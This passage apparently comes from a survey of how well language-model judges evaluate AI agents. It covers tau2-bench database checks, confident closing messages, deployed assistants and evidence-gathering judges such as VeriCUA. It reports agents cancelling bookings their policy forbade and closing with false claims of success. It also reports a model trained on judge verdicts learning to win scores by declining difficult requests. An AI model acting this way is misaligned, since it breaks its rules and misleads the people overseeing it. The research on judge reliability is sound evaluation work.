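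Code compared each plan with the correct calls and gave four scores from 0 to 1, for the choice of tools, the arguments, the order of the calls and how much of the request they covered. Six judges scored the same four aspects as 0, 0.5 or 1, once with the correct calls as a reference and once without. Verma and colleagues measured how closely a judge followed the code:

alignment = average of (1 − |code's score − judge's score|)

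In one task, a user asks whether a card payment looks unusual. The correct plan analyzes the time of the payment, then the amount, and then combines the two results. One model analyzed the amount first. The code scored the order 0.33 because only the last of the three calls was in the expected position, but the judge scored it 1. The other three scores matched, so alignment was (1 + 1 + 0.33 + 1)/4, or 83%. The judge's score is arguably better, since the first two calls don't depend on each other. Alignment measures agreement with a strict rule, so lower alignment doesn't always mean the judge is wrong.

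The table gives each judge's average over the five models, calculated from the published results. The last row shows a grader that gives every plan full marks without reading it. Its alignment equals the code's average score for the plans.

| Judge | Easy, with reference | Easy, without | Hard, with reference | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 92% | 91% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 90% | 83% | 78% |
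| GPT-OSS-20B | 87% | 90% | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 91% | 80% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 91% | 81% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 91% | 78% | 79% |
| Full marks for every plan | 89% | 89% | 75% | 75% |

Alignment fell by about 8 points from easy to hard tasks with the reference and 12 without it. Verma and colleagues report that all six judges ended up between 77% and 82% on hard tasks without a reference, and they call this a ceiling that a more capable judge can't overcome. The range was wider when plans were grouped by the model that wrote them, from 69% for the weakest model to 85% for the strongest.

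The last row suggests a simpler explanation for much of this pattern, which is that harder requests led to worse plans and the judges mostly failed to notice. Without a reference, the judges were only about 2 to 4 points better on hard tasks than a grader that gives full marks to everything, and they were no better on Llama 3.3 70B's plans for hard tasks. The prompt was partly responsible, because it told judges without a reference to give full marks by default. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, alignment on hard tasks rose by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest models' plans but by at most 1 point for the others.

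Two frontier judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse overall when they saw the reference, by 1.5 and 3.9 points respectively. The reference hurt GPT-5.4 on easier tasks but helped it slightly on hard ones. Verma and colleagues attribute the losses to judges relying too heavily on the reference. To test this, they gave judges the correct calls for a different task as the reference. QwQ-32B's alignment was almost the same as with no reference, so it apparently ignored the irrelevant calls. Gemini's alignment was nearly the same as with the right reference, although a judge that compared plans closely with the wrong calls would have marked almost all of them down. Gemini therefore seems to have responded more to the presence of a reference than to its contents.

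Verma and colleagues also varied the judges' settings:

- **Rubrics.** Asking for a separate score on each criterion, instead of a free-form assessment, raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one pairing of judge and model. For a second pairing, the gain was 3.9 points on easy tasks, but on hard tasks there was a loss of 0.8.
- **Reasoning.** Letting QwQ-32B reason before answering changed alignment by at most 0.3 points in 24 comparisons.
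- **Temperature.** Changing the randomness of the judge's output made a difference of at most 0.6 points.

People checked the code by reviewing its scores for 120 hard tasks, and they agreed with 92.7% of the scores. Agreement was lowest for tool arguments, at 82.5%, mostly because the code penalized optional arguments that the tool accepts. Only one person reviewed each task. Reviewers also saw the code's scores first, which could have raised agreement, as may have happened with the Universal Verifier.

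Verma and colleagues then ranked the judges by their alignment with the human-corrected scores. GPT-OSS-120B came first, and QwQ-32B fell from first place to fourth. This ranking is doubtful because the reviewers disagreed with 35 of 480 scores, and correcting those can change a judge's alignment by at most 7.3 points, but the published changes reach 10.2.

### When a reference answer helps

Kumar and colleagues found that the value of a reference depends on how many correct answers a task has. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked sentences in news summaries for errors. In another, it checked answers to questions that have a single correct answer. The table gives its balanced accuracy:

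| What the judge sees besides the text it is checking | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| A correct reference answer | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| The source material | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| Both | 61.8% | About 90% |

Giving the judge a reference summary along with the article raised the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31% to 70%. An article can be summarized well in many ways, but the judge often flagged true sentences that the reference left out. When a question has a single answer, a reference is enough to determine whether a response is correct.

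Many agent tasks are more like summaries, because several sequences of calls can reach the same goal. The finding may help explain why some judges did worse with a reference in *AgentJudgeBench*, but Kumar and colleagues did not test agent runs, and their result for summaries comes from one judge and one collection of articles. Other predictions the team wrote down before its experiments fared less well, and of the 81 it tested, 32 met the standard it had set.

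In a test on answers based on retrieved passages, the judge kept 98% of the error recall it had with the full text when given only the most relevant 11%, although false alarms rose slightly. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents around the right source lowered recall by 2 to 5 points. Replacing the right source with a wrong one was much worse, and the judge then raised more false alarms than it did with no source at all. These results give some support to judges that select relevant screenshots from long agent runs, provided that they select the right ones.

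### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Mohammadi also let Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 refund cases itself. Fixed rules found faults in 13 runs, all early stops. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these 13, although it had flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops. The planted early stops all ended with the same message, which said the agent was looking into the matter. In the seven runs the judge missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution. The human-labelled collections contain many similar cases of judges accepting an agent's account.

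The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13 natural faults, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the rules had passed, while the step-checking judge flagged 4 of those 47. The step-checking judge's decisive advantage on planted faults therefore does not appear here. The comparison is rough because there were few faults, the same model acted as agent and judge, and the rules can't detect two of the six kinds of fault.

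Planting a fault can also leave clues. In 75 of the planted runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount but the reply still stated the right one, because the program had changed only the refund. A judge that saw the steps could notice the mismatch. When the Qwen agent wrote its own replies, it always stated the amount it had refunded. Natural errors also tend to lead to further errors, while each planted run contains a single edit in an otherwise correct record.

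Some researchers plant faults while the agent is running, so that it can react to them. The correct label is then less certain, as *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed with 1,191 runs of service agents. In one kind of fault, a tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it hasn't. An agent can discover this by reading the reservation again, but it may do so before or after telling the customer that the change went through. In 44 runs, an agent relied on false information of this kind and contrary evidence appeared at some point, but the evidence appeared before the agent relied on the information in only 17. An experimenter who assumed that the agent had ignored the evidence in all 44 runs would have mislabelled the other 27, and would have marked a judge wrong for labelling them correctly.

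A judge's developers can reduce these problems by testing it on both planted errors and errors in agents' real work. *MBABench* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheet tasks, first planted specific errors in correct spreadsheets to see whether its judge noticed small mistakes. It then had experts annotate real attempts by agents, and the judge agreed with 92% of their 408 annotations.

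## Judges compared with database checks on service agents

Customer-service agents change records in a database, so researchers can test judges of their work more directly. After a run, code compares the database with the state it should be in, and researchers check whether the judge's verdict matches the result. Several studies from 2026 do this with τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent talks to a simulated customer, uses tools to look up and change records, and has to follow a written policy that sometimes requires it to refuse. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a safeguard for such agents, counts 24 tasks that require a refusal among the benchmark's 50 airline tasks.

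### A cancellation the policy forbids

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) follows one airline run throughout the study. A customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The booking software allows the cancellation because it doesn't check the cancellation rules, and the policy warns of this twice (*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, 2026). The database check fails the run because the reservation should still exist, but a judge that reads the conversation passes it.

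Im also graded the run with a much simpler check, which asks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one:

| | Agent changed the database | Agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Task calls for a change | Pass | Fail (missed action) |
| Task calls for no change | Fail (forbidden write) | Pass (correct refusal) |

The cancellation is a forbidden write, meaning a change that the agent should have refused to make.

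Two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 50 airline and 40 retail tasks. Each model tried each task three times without safeguards and three times with each of three sets of safeguards, making 2,160 runs in all. Im graded every run with the database check, the simple check, and a GPT-4.1 mini judge, once without the policy and once with it. The judge saw the conversation and the tool calls but not the expected result.

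The judge without the policy gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs but matched the database check on only 56.2%. Of the 2,160 runs, the database check passed 1,153 and the judge passed 2,065 (96%), including 929 of the 1,007 that the database check failed. A grader that passed every run would have matched the database check on 53.4%, so the judge's kappa, calculated from these counts, is only about 0.07. Its consistency is also less impressive than it looks, because two judges that each passed about 95% of runs at random would agree about 90% of the time.

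### What people found in 120 runs

The database check can be wrong too, so two people labelled a sample of 120 runs without seeing any grader's verdict or the expected result. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each run: did the agent handle the task correctly, did it comply with the policy, and was it right to change the database or leave it alone? In 55 runs, all three answers were yes. The sample contained 11 forbidden writes.

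The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. It had seen shortened versions of long conversations, so Im repeated the test with the full versions and added two stronger models. In the table of results, agreement is weighted so the sample represents all 2,160 runs, and the last two columns are unweighted counts.

| Grader | Agreement with people on the task | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
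|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 62% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 62% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple check | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| Database check | 82% | 0 | 9 |
| Grader that passes every run | 57% | 11 | 0 |

The two older models were barely better than a grader that passes every run. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 forbidden writes even when it had the rules and the full record of the agent's actions, so missing information doesn't explain their poor results.

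Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model, did better but still passed more than half of the forbidden writes. With the policy, it caught all of them but also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct runs. Im concludes that the policy made Sol stricter but no better at telling correct runs from incorrect ones, and the counts support this. Without the policy, Sol failed 64% of the runs in which the agent's decision about the database was wrong and 20% of the fully correct runs. With the policy, it failed 96% and 73%, so the gap shrank.

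### Why the simple check does well

The simple check has information that the judges lack. Each task in the benchmark comes with a list of correct actions, which the check uses to determine whether the task requires any change to the database. When a customer requests a forbidden cancellation, knowing that no change is required is most of what is needed to grade the agent.

The database check's perfect score on the 11 forbidden writes also follows from how they were defined. Im counted a run as a forbidden write only if the annotators rejected the agent's decision and the agent had made a change in a task that called for none. The check fails every run that meets the second condition. A run in which the agent made both a permitted change and a forbidden one would not be in this set, and the check would pass it.

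A fairer comparison uses all 53 runs in which people judged that the agent made the wrong decision about the database. The simple check caught 24 of them: the 11 forbidden writes and 13 runs in which the agent didn't make a required change. In 25 of the 29 runs it missed, the agent made a change when one was due, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. For example, the check passes an agent that cancels the wrong reservation, as long as the task called for some change. The database check caught 40 of the 53. Sol without the policy caught 34, but it raised more false alarms than the simple check, and the two did not differ significantly in overall agreement with people.

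Im suggests that a company could use the simple check on a deployed agent by specifying whether each type of request should lead to a change. This would work for requests that the policy always allows or always forbids. But the airline allows some cancellations and forbids others, depending on facts such as when the customer booked. Deciding whether a cancellation request should lead to a change requires applying the policy to the customer's records, and the agent got that step wrong.

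### Safeguards with the same weakness

Without safeguards, agents made forbidden writes in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs. Im attributes the difference to the airline tasks, many of which tempt the agent to break a rule.

The safeguards used GPT-4.1 mini to review each change before the agent made it, so they were in effect judges that worked during the run. They did not significantly reduce forbidden writes, and they sometimes blocked legitimate changes. In one retail run, the reviewing model rejected a valid change to an order five times, mostly because it could find no confirmation that the order was still pending, and the agent had to give up. The order's status was at character 950 of a tool's response, but the software passed only the first 800 characters to the reviewing model. Im did not measure how many other blocked changes had the same cause.

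### How far the results can be trusted

The main finding, that the GPT-4.1 mini judge passed nearly everything, rests on 2,160 runs and is solid for that judge. The findings about Sol are much less certain, because 6 passes out of 11 forbidden writes is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 28% to 79%. All the judges and both agents were OpenAI models, and the agents were already old when the study appeared in November 2026.

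Im was one of the two annotators, and the other was a colleague at the same company who had no part in designing the study. Hiding the graders' verdicts from them reduced the risk of bias, but Im had designed the study and knew what kind of failure it was about. The two resolved 80 of the 360 labels by discussion. When Im left those out, 10 forbidden writes remained, and the judge still passed all of them.

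The labels for policy compliance are the weakest. The annotators first agreed on 65% of runs, with a kappa of 0.317. After meeting, they decided to judge compliance only by the final state and labelled all the runs again. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa fell slightly to 0.306, because both annotators now called most runs compliant, which made chance agreement more likely. Kappa was higher for the other labels, at 0.69 for the task and 0.48 for the decision about the database. None of the graders matched the compliance labels better than a rule that calls every run compliant. The study therefore shows how the graders handled one clear kind of policy violation, but not which grader is best at recognizing violations in general.

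### Confident closing messages

Judges also fail to detect when an agent says it has finished but the database is wrong. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight models from the benchmark's public leaderboard. In 616 of the 1,730 runs that failed the database check, the agent ended by reporting success. This happened in 45% of airline failures and 47% of retail failures, but only 3% in telecom, where the customer can also operate the software and may notice that nothing has changed.

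Advani calls these runs false successes and identified them by searching the closing message for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled". A person who reviewed 200 labels agreed with 91.5% of them. An agent that cancels a reservation against the policy and truthfully reports the cancellation would also count as a false success, because it fails the database check and its message sounds confident.

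Advani then tested whether five judges could tell false successes from real ones. The judges ran on models from 2024 and 2025, and Advani tried five prompts with each. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the closing message was removed. The same model scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions.

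Advani's explanation is that judges trust confident closing messages. Among failed runs, judges rated those with such messages as much more successful than those in which the agent admitted failure. The message therefore influences the verdict, but it can't be the whole explanation, because removing it only improved the best judge from 0.58 to 0.64.

A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Advani also reports that, when each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison is misleading because the two methods were scored on different mixtures of runs. The published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs and almost half of the judge's. With that many false successes, even a perfect judge could find little more than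 a fifth of them by flagging 10% of runs. AUROC doesn't depend on the mixture, so the classifier was still better, but by less than the recall figures suggest. The classifier also needs labelled runs from the same kind of service. When it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC averaged about 0.67, hardly better than the best judge's.

A judge that is too strict can be just as uninformative. Naagarajan and Streif had Mistral Small rate how likely each τ-bench run was to have failed. It flagged 97% of the runs, including all 64 successes, and its AUROC was 0.48. They point out that some tasks require no change to the database, so a correct refusal and a failure to act can both end with the same polite message transferring the customer to a human.

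A test that contains only failures can't reveal this problem. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) reports that a judge using the newer DeepSeek-v4-flash found a fault in 24 of 29 failed retail runs, a much higher share than the older judges caught in Im's study. However, the test included no successful runs.

### What the database check misses

The database check can pass an agent that skipped a required step, such as the identity check in the earlier refund example. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks to cancel a reservation and says they booked it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. An agent that cancels without looking up the booking date will leave the database correct if the customer is telling the truth, but will break the policy if the customer is lying.

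Rabinovich and colleagues call this a near-miss and look for it as follows:

1. A language model turns the written policy into code that decides whether each kind of change is allowed.
2. After a run, a program executes this code for every change the agent made and notes which facts the code has to look up, such as the booking date.
3. The program searches the earlier part of the run for a tool call that gave the agent the same facts.
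4. If there is none and the final database is correct, the run is a near-miss.

Six agents each completed 200 runs on a corrected version of the airline tasks. Depending on the agent, near-misses made up 4% to 8.5% of all runs and 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed something. Among those runs with changes, GPT-5 had the highest rate, at 17%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of 12%. In the most common near-miss, the agent changed a customer's flights without confirming that the new flight was available.

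One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand to validate the method, and the version they adopted matched every label. But it was the best of four versions tested on those runs, which contained only about 28 near-misses. Another version, which used code from a different model, was right in only 35% to 41% of the cases it reported. The researchers also had to add two lookup tools that the benchmark lacked. Agents skipped one of these more often than any other lookup, although the method accepted other ways of getting the same information.

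The other two versions used a language model to search the run for the missing facts, and they found 71% to 100% of the near-misses, with a precision of 74% to 100%. These models did far better than the judges in Im's study, but their task was easier. The policy code identified which facts mattered, so the models only had to determine whether the agent had already retrieved a particular fact.

Near-misses could also explain some of the correct runs that Sol marked as failures when it had the policy. Im's annotators judged compliance by the final state, so they would probably have accepted a run in which the agent skipped a lookup, while Sol may have failed it. But near-misses seem too rare to explain most of the 40 runs Sol failed, unless it was also applying other rules, such as asking the customer for confirmation.

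Broader definitions give much higher figures. Advani describes a study by Cao and colleagues that found violations of procedure in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench had scored as successes. The study relied partly on language-model judges and also counted faults such as made-up statements to the customer.

People can also disagree about what the policy permits. *Soteria* (2026), which describes another safeguard, criticizes τ²-bench for giving full credit to an agent that upgraded a reservation to business class in order to cancel it. The paper considers the upgrade a forbidden workaround. But the upgrade also changes the database, so the agent apparently got full credit because the expected result included it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* reports another airline task in which the reference solution upgrades a basic-economy reservation before changing its flights.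 The benchmark's designers may have read the policy as allowing such upgrades. If so, a judge could disagree with the database check without misreading either the run or the policy.

### A food-ordering agent

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. The agent searches a menu, fills a cart and places the order once the customer confirms. They tested it for a Singapore coffee brand, in English and Mandarin, using conversations that a program generated from 34 kinds of scenario, such as large groups, cancellations and dietary needs.

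A judge scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice, and personalized the service. The judge could also note a suspected bug. A separate release gate decided whether the conversation passed.

To find the real defects, an analyst read the conversations and tool calls in full and recorded a problem as a pattern only if it recurred. In one batch, the company's automatic checks had caught 2 of 9 such patterns, hence the "one in five" in the paper's title. In a batch of 100 conversations, the analyst confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged none. For a third batch, reviewers raised 147 suspected issues, and a verifier whose job was to refute them confirmed 85. Zhang and colleagues call this review "human-in-the-loop" but write that the verifier was "prompted", so some of the reviewers may have been language models.

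We can learn little about the judge from the result of 0 out of 23, because the gate didn't use any of the judge's three scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or with order confirmation. The scoring system had no category for such problems, and in 113 of the 114 cases the judge gave the low score to brand voice. A developer who read only the scores would have tried to fix the agent's tone. In one scenario, a customer with dairy products in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The judge recorded this safety problem under brand voice.

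Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects but had no category for reporting them. This is probably true of some defects, but they didn't check how many of the judge's notes were correct. When two annotators labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output, one found a defect in 15 and the other in 9. Together they found defects in 16, or 20%, whereas the judge had reported a suspected bug in 57% of the conversations it evaluated. Unless the samples were very different or the annotators overlooked most of the defects, many of the notes must have been false alarms. Connecting the notes to the gate would then have blocked many good conversations. Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate, but they haven't tested this.

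The percentages can't be applied to other companies because they come from one agent, one brand and one judge, and because the program deliberately generated many of the long, complicated conversations that cause trouble. A single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. In a different sample, two annotators judged whether each conversation had a defect and agreed with a kappa of 0.61. The two design faults are easier to generalize, because any team can check whether its judge has a category for each serious kind of failure and whether a low score has any consequence.

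### Other deployed systems

Shopify reports a much better result for Sidekick, an assistant that helps merchants run their online shops. In Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, at least three product experts label real conversations, and the company revises its judges' prompts until the judges agree with the experts. Kappa between the judges and the experts rose from 0.02 to 0.61, while kappa between people was 0.69. Shopify doesn't say how many conversations it used or whether it tested the final prompts on new ones, so the 0.61 may be too optimistic. When Shopify trained a model on the judges' verdicts, the model learned to get good scores by explaining why it couldn't help with difficult requests, and Shopify had to correct the judges.

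Live trials can also test a judge, by showing whether the agent it prefers does better with customers. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* with an agent that answers questions about a referral program. The agent can only read records, so it can't make a forbidden write. They built a judge to compare answers with those of human operators and calibrated it against human annotations. The judge preferred one version of the agent in 74% of comparisons that weren't ties. But in a nine-day trial with real customers, that version closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, while the other closed 84.4%. Expert reviewers also found critical errors in 2.8% of the preferred version's conversations and 0.9% of the other's.

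The judge may have measured resemblance to the operators' answers quite accurately, but resemblance was a poor guide to how well the agent served customers. A second judge, which checked for unsupported statements and broken rules, was more useful. It flagged 8.6% of the better version's answers and 13.6% of those from a third version, trained to imitate a stronger model. Experts who reviewed live conversations found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the better version's answers and 5.0% of the third version's. The judge's rates aren't comparable with the experts' because the judge graded harder conversations and counted more kinds of error, but both reviews found fewer problems in the better version's answers.

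Other teams use people to catch failures that their automatic checks miss. Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* describes judges that do most of the grading, but engineers still review a sample by hand for every release and label outputs every few weeks to check whether the judges have drifted from human standards. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system in daily use that failed unnoticed while nearly all of its 4,286 tests and 827 other checks kept passing. A person who used the product like a customer found more of these failures than any automatic method. A language model that reviewed the previous day's output found real faults, including a fabrication, but it had bugs of its own, one of which made it report that a complete text had been cut off.

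## Judges that gather their own evidence

Many of the mistakes described so far happened because the judge lacked the one fact that would have settled the question, and the experiments with planted faults showed that a better model can't supply it. An evidence-gathering judge can look for it after the agent has stopped, for example by opening files or querying databases. (The Universal Verifier reads only the recorded run.)

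In most studies, judges that can gather their own evidence are more accurate than judges that can't. But they often misinterpret what they find, and some evidence is gone by the time they look for it.

### From criterion to verdict

In one of the phone runs described earlier, the agent wrote a note with the right title and text but never saved it, and judges running on Qwen passed it. A screenshot of the finished text gives little reason to fail the run. VeriCUA, the judge that Sun and colleagues built to sort requirements into met, unmet and unknown, can also inspect the phone. It would handle such a run roughly as follows:

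1. **Inspect the app.** The judge finds out which notes app the phone uses and where the app stores its data.
2. **Read the criterion.** The instruction requires a saved note with a certain text.
3. **Choose a check.** A screenshot can't settle whether the note was saved, so the judge decides to search the app's database for the text.
4. **Run the check and record the result.** The search finds nothing. A program stores this result with a label for the kind of evidence it is.
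5. **Decide, continue or abstain.** The judge may have searched the wrong place, so it runs a second, different check, such as listing the files in the app's folder. If that also shows no note, the run fails. If the results don't settle the matter, the judge abstains.

The program that runs the checks also assigns the labels, so the judge can't present the agent's closing message as an observation of the phone. The program rejects any finding that cites a check the judge never ran. The judge can use the agent's claims to decide where to look, but not as evidence that a requirement is met.

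This kind of access can correct both false passes and false failures. In one run, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two simpler judges passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media storage. In another run, the agent had queued some tracks in the right order, but only the app's database showed this. The simpler judges failed that run and VeriCUA passed it.

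### The first study

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "Agent-as-a-Judge" in a paper of the same title. They wrote 55 small AI-development tasks, with 365 requirements in total, and gave them to three coding agents running on GPT-4o. One task requires images with hidden text, at 1080p resolution, saved in a particular folder. A judge that can open the folder can check most of these requirements directly.

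Three experts assessed every requirement separately and then debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Before the debate, pairs of experts had disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of requirements. The table gives agreement with the consensus when the judges had no record of the agents' steps:

| Coding agent | Plain judge | Evidence-gathering judge | Single expert, average |
|---|---|---|---|
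| MetaGPT | 84% | 89% | 89% |
| GPT-Pilot | 65% | 84% | 85% |
| OpenHands | 60% | 90% | 86% |

The plain judge was far too strict with OpenHands, finding that it had met 11% of the requirements when the experts found that it had met 43%. The comparison with single experts slightly favors the experts, because they had helped to form the consensus.

Zhuge and colleagues also added the judge's abilities one at a time. On OpenHands, agreement was 65% when the judge could only answer questions about the requirement. It rose to 76% when the judge also had a map of the project, 82% when it could read files, and 90% when it could locate the files relevant to a requirement. Two other parts didn't help. A planner that chose the judge's next action was unstable, and a memory of earlier verdicts made results worse because one mistake led to others. The best version was therefore closer to a fixed procedure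 for finding and reading files than to an agent that decides for itself what to check. It could not run the agents' code to test whether a program worked.

The experts spent 86.5 hours on the evaluation, which would cost about $1,300 at an assumed wage of $15 an hour. The evidence-gathering judge took just under two hours and cost $31. The plain judge took 11 minutes but cost almost as much, $30, because it didn't select which material to read.

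### AJ-Bench

A single set of coding tasks can't show whether the approach works elsewhere. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tested the approach on 155 tasks and 516 trajectories from web research, work with files and databases, and office software. For the files, databases and office software, the researchers replayed the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state so the judge could inspect it.

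Tools raised the average F1 of GPT-5-mini from 59.0% to 72.4% and that of DeepSeek V3.2 from 64.5% to 77.3%. With tools, DeepSeek outscored the best judges without them, but GPT-5-mini still scored below the 75.1% that Gemini 3 Pro reached without tools. The results therefore only partly support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that weaker models that gather evidence beat the best judges that don't.

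F1 also makes these judges look better than they are. About half of the runs succeeded, so a grader that passed every run would have an F1 of 62% to 67% on the file, database and office tasks. With tools, DeepSeek still passed 49% of the failed runs on file tasks and 57% on database tasks, compared with 50% and 70% without them. On one set of web-research tasks, tools raised its false positive rate from 21% to 36%, although it also recognized many more of the correct results. Tools helped GPT-5-mini much more on spreadsheets, where its false positive rate fell from 37% to 9%.

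When DeepSeek still judged wrongly, it had more often misread a tool's output or drawn the wrong conclusion from correct evidence than skipped a necessary check. The share of its errors that involved a skipped check varied by kind of task but was never above 22%.

One agent had to find a mathematics paper and rename it "answer.html", but it never renamed anything. The judge searched for the file and correctly wrote that the agent had not created it, but the recorded verdict was a pass, perhaps because the judge ran out of tokens or because the software extracted the wrong part of its answer. In another run, the agent had to move "all files with duplicate content" to a new folder but left one copy of each where it was. The judge found every duplicate, considered both readings of the instruction and accepted the agent's, but the benchmark's script required all the copies to be moved. More evidence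 could not have resolved this disagreement, because it was about what the instruction meant.

### VeriCUA and the effect of abstaining

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues published results for VeriCUA on 361 runs from OSWorld, comparing its verdicts with those of the official checks. VeriCUA's accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 73.4% for a judge that used only the screen. Its false positive rate was 13.9%, compared with 27.9% for the screen-only judge.

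These figures count every abstention as a "fail". The published percentages imply approximately the following counts:

| | Official check: success | Official check: failure |
|---|---|---|
| VeriCUA passed the run | 114 | 28 |
| VeriCUA failed the run | 4 | 136 |
| VeriCUA abstained | 42 | 37 |

The 37 abstentions on failed runs count as correct verdicts, which lowers the false positive rate. Without them, VeriCUA passed 28 of 164 failed runs, or 17%, still well below 27.9%. The 42 abstentions on successful runs count as errors and make up nearly all the successes VeriCUA missed. On the runs it decided, VeriCUA was right 88.7% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with the other judge's 73.4%, because the runs VeriCUA abstained on were probably harder.

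Whether abstaining is useful depends on how the verdicts are used. A developer selecting successful runs can discard the uncertain ones, and a company can send them to a person. But someone who needs a success rate has to decide how to count them. Counting them all as failures here would give a rate of 39%, compared with the official 44%.

The official checks also contain errors. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of the 28 false positives were successes that the check had marked as failures. If so, VeriCUA rarely passed a true failure. But the same faulty labels would have counted against the other judges, so we can't tell from them how much larger VeriCUA's lead should be.

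The screen-only judge was a weak baseline. It saw only the final screenshot and answered in one word, so some of VeriCUA's advantage may come from spending more effort on each run. A second comparison suggests that access to the machine isn't enough on its own. Sun and colleagues had a model with full access write one checking script per task and run it once. This method was 75.9% accurate on OSWorld, with a false positive rate of 25.9%, hardly better than the screen-only judge. The model wrote each script without first inspecting the application, and such scripts can look for data in the wrong place.

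The clearest evidence that access to stored data helps a judge comes from Sun and colleagues' tests of VeriCUA on AndroidWorld. When VeriCUA could inspect only the screen, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs and recognized 58% of successes. Letting it also read files and databases raised these figures to 82% and 88%. It made three false positives in each case.

When VeriCUA had only recordings to work with, its advantage almost disappeared on the full set of 1,019 runs in *OSReward*, where it was right 87.2% of the time and a single call to the same model was right 87.0% of the time. On the 284 hard runs, VeriCUA was right 70.4% of the time and the single call 57.0%. But most of those runs were failures, which favors a stricter judge. In balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight, VeriCUA led by only 68.3% to 65.2%. One call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did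 about as well as VeriCUA on the hard runs and better on the full set.

### State that has vanished and actions that leave no trace

A judge that starts after the agent's run ends can inspect only what is left. By then a flight's price may have changed, or the agent may have deleted a temporary file. Sun and colleagues reduce this problem on AndroidWorld by saving a copy of the phone's state when the agent stops. They also record the apps' stored data before the agent starts, so that the judge can tell a new video from an old one. Neither is possible on someone else's live shopping site. *AJ-Bench* largely avoids the problem because Shi and colleagues removed time-sensitive research tasks and office tasks whose final state they could not reproduce. Its results may therefore overstate how well judges evaluate agents on live websites.

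Some misconduct, such as reading a private file or skipping the identity check in the earlier refund example, never shows in the final state. VeriCUA isn't designed to detect it. Its prompts tell the model to write requirements about the final state and to ignore the steps the agent took to reach it. Evidence of such misconduct has to come from records that software makes while the agent works.

Web requests are one such record. When an agent sets a filter on a shopping site, the browser usually sends the chosen values to the server, even if the next screenshot doesn't show them. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge called NavEval that reads these requests along with the agent's actions and the last screenshot. Fixed rules first remove random fields and requests to unrelated sites. NavEval receives facts that a judge working from screenshots would miss, though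 it doesn't investigate anything itself.

With both judges running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, NavEval agreed with human reviewers on 91.2% of runs and WebJudge on 81.0%. The reviewers could not see NavEval's verdicts. Agents succeeded on only 21% to 29% of these tasks on average, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with the reviewers roughly 70% to 80% of the time, and WebJudge was barely above that range.

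Dong and colleagues credit the requests for most of the improvement. Their experiments don't fully establish this. Removing the filtering rules lowered agreement to 87.8%, but they never tested the judge without the requests. They also report 97.0% agreement on Online-Mind2Web, about ten points above WebJudge. Their WebJudge figures for Browser Use are identical to those published by WebJudge's developers, so the two judges may have graded different runs.

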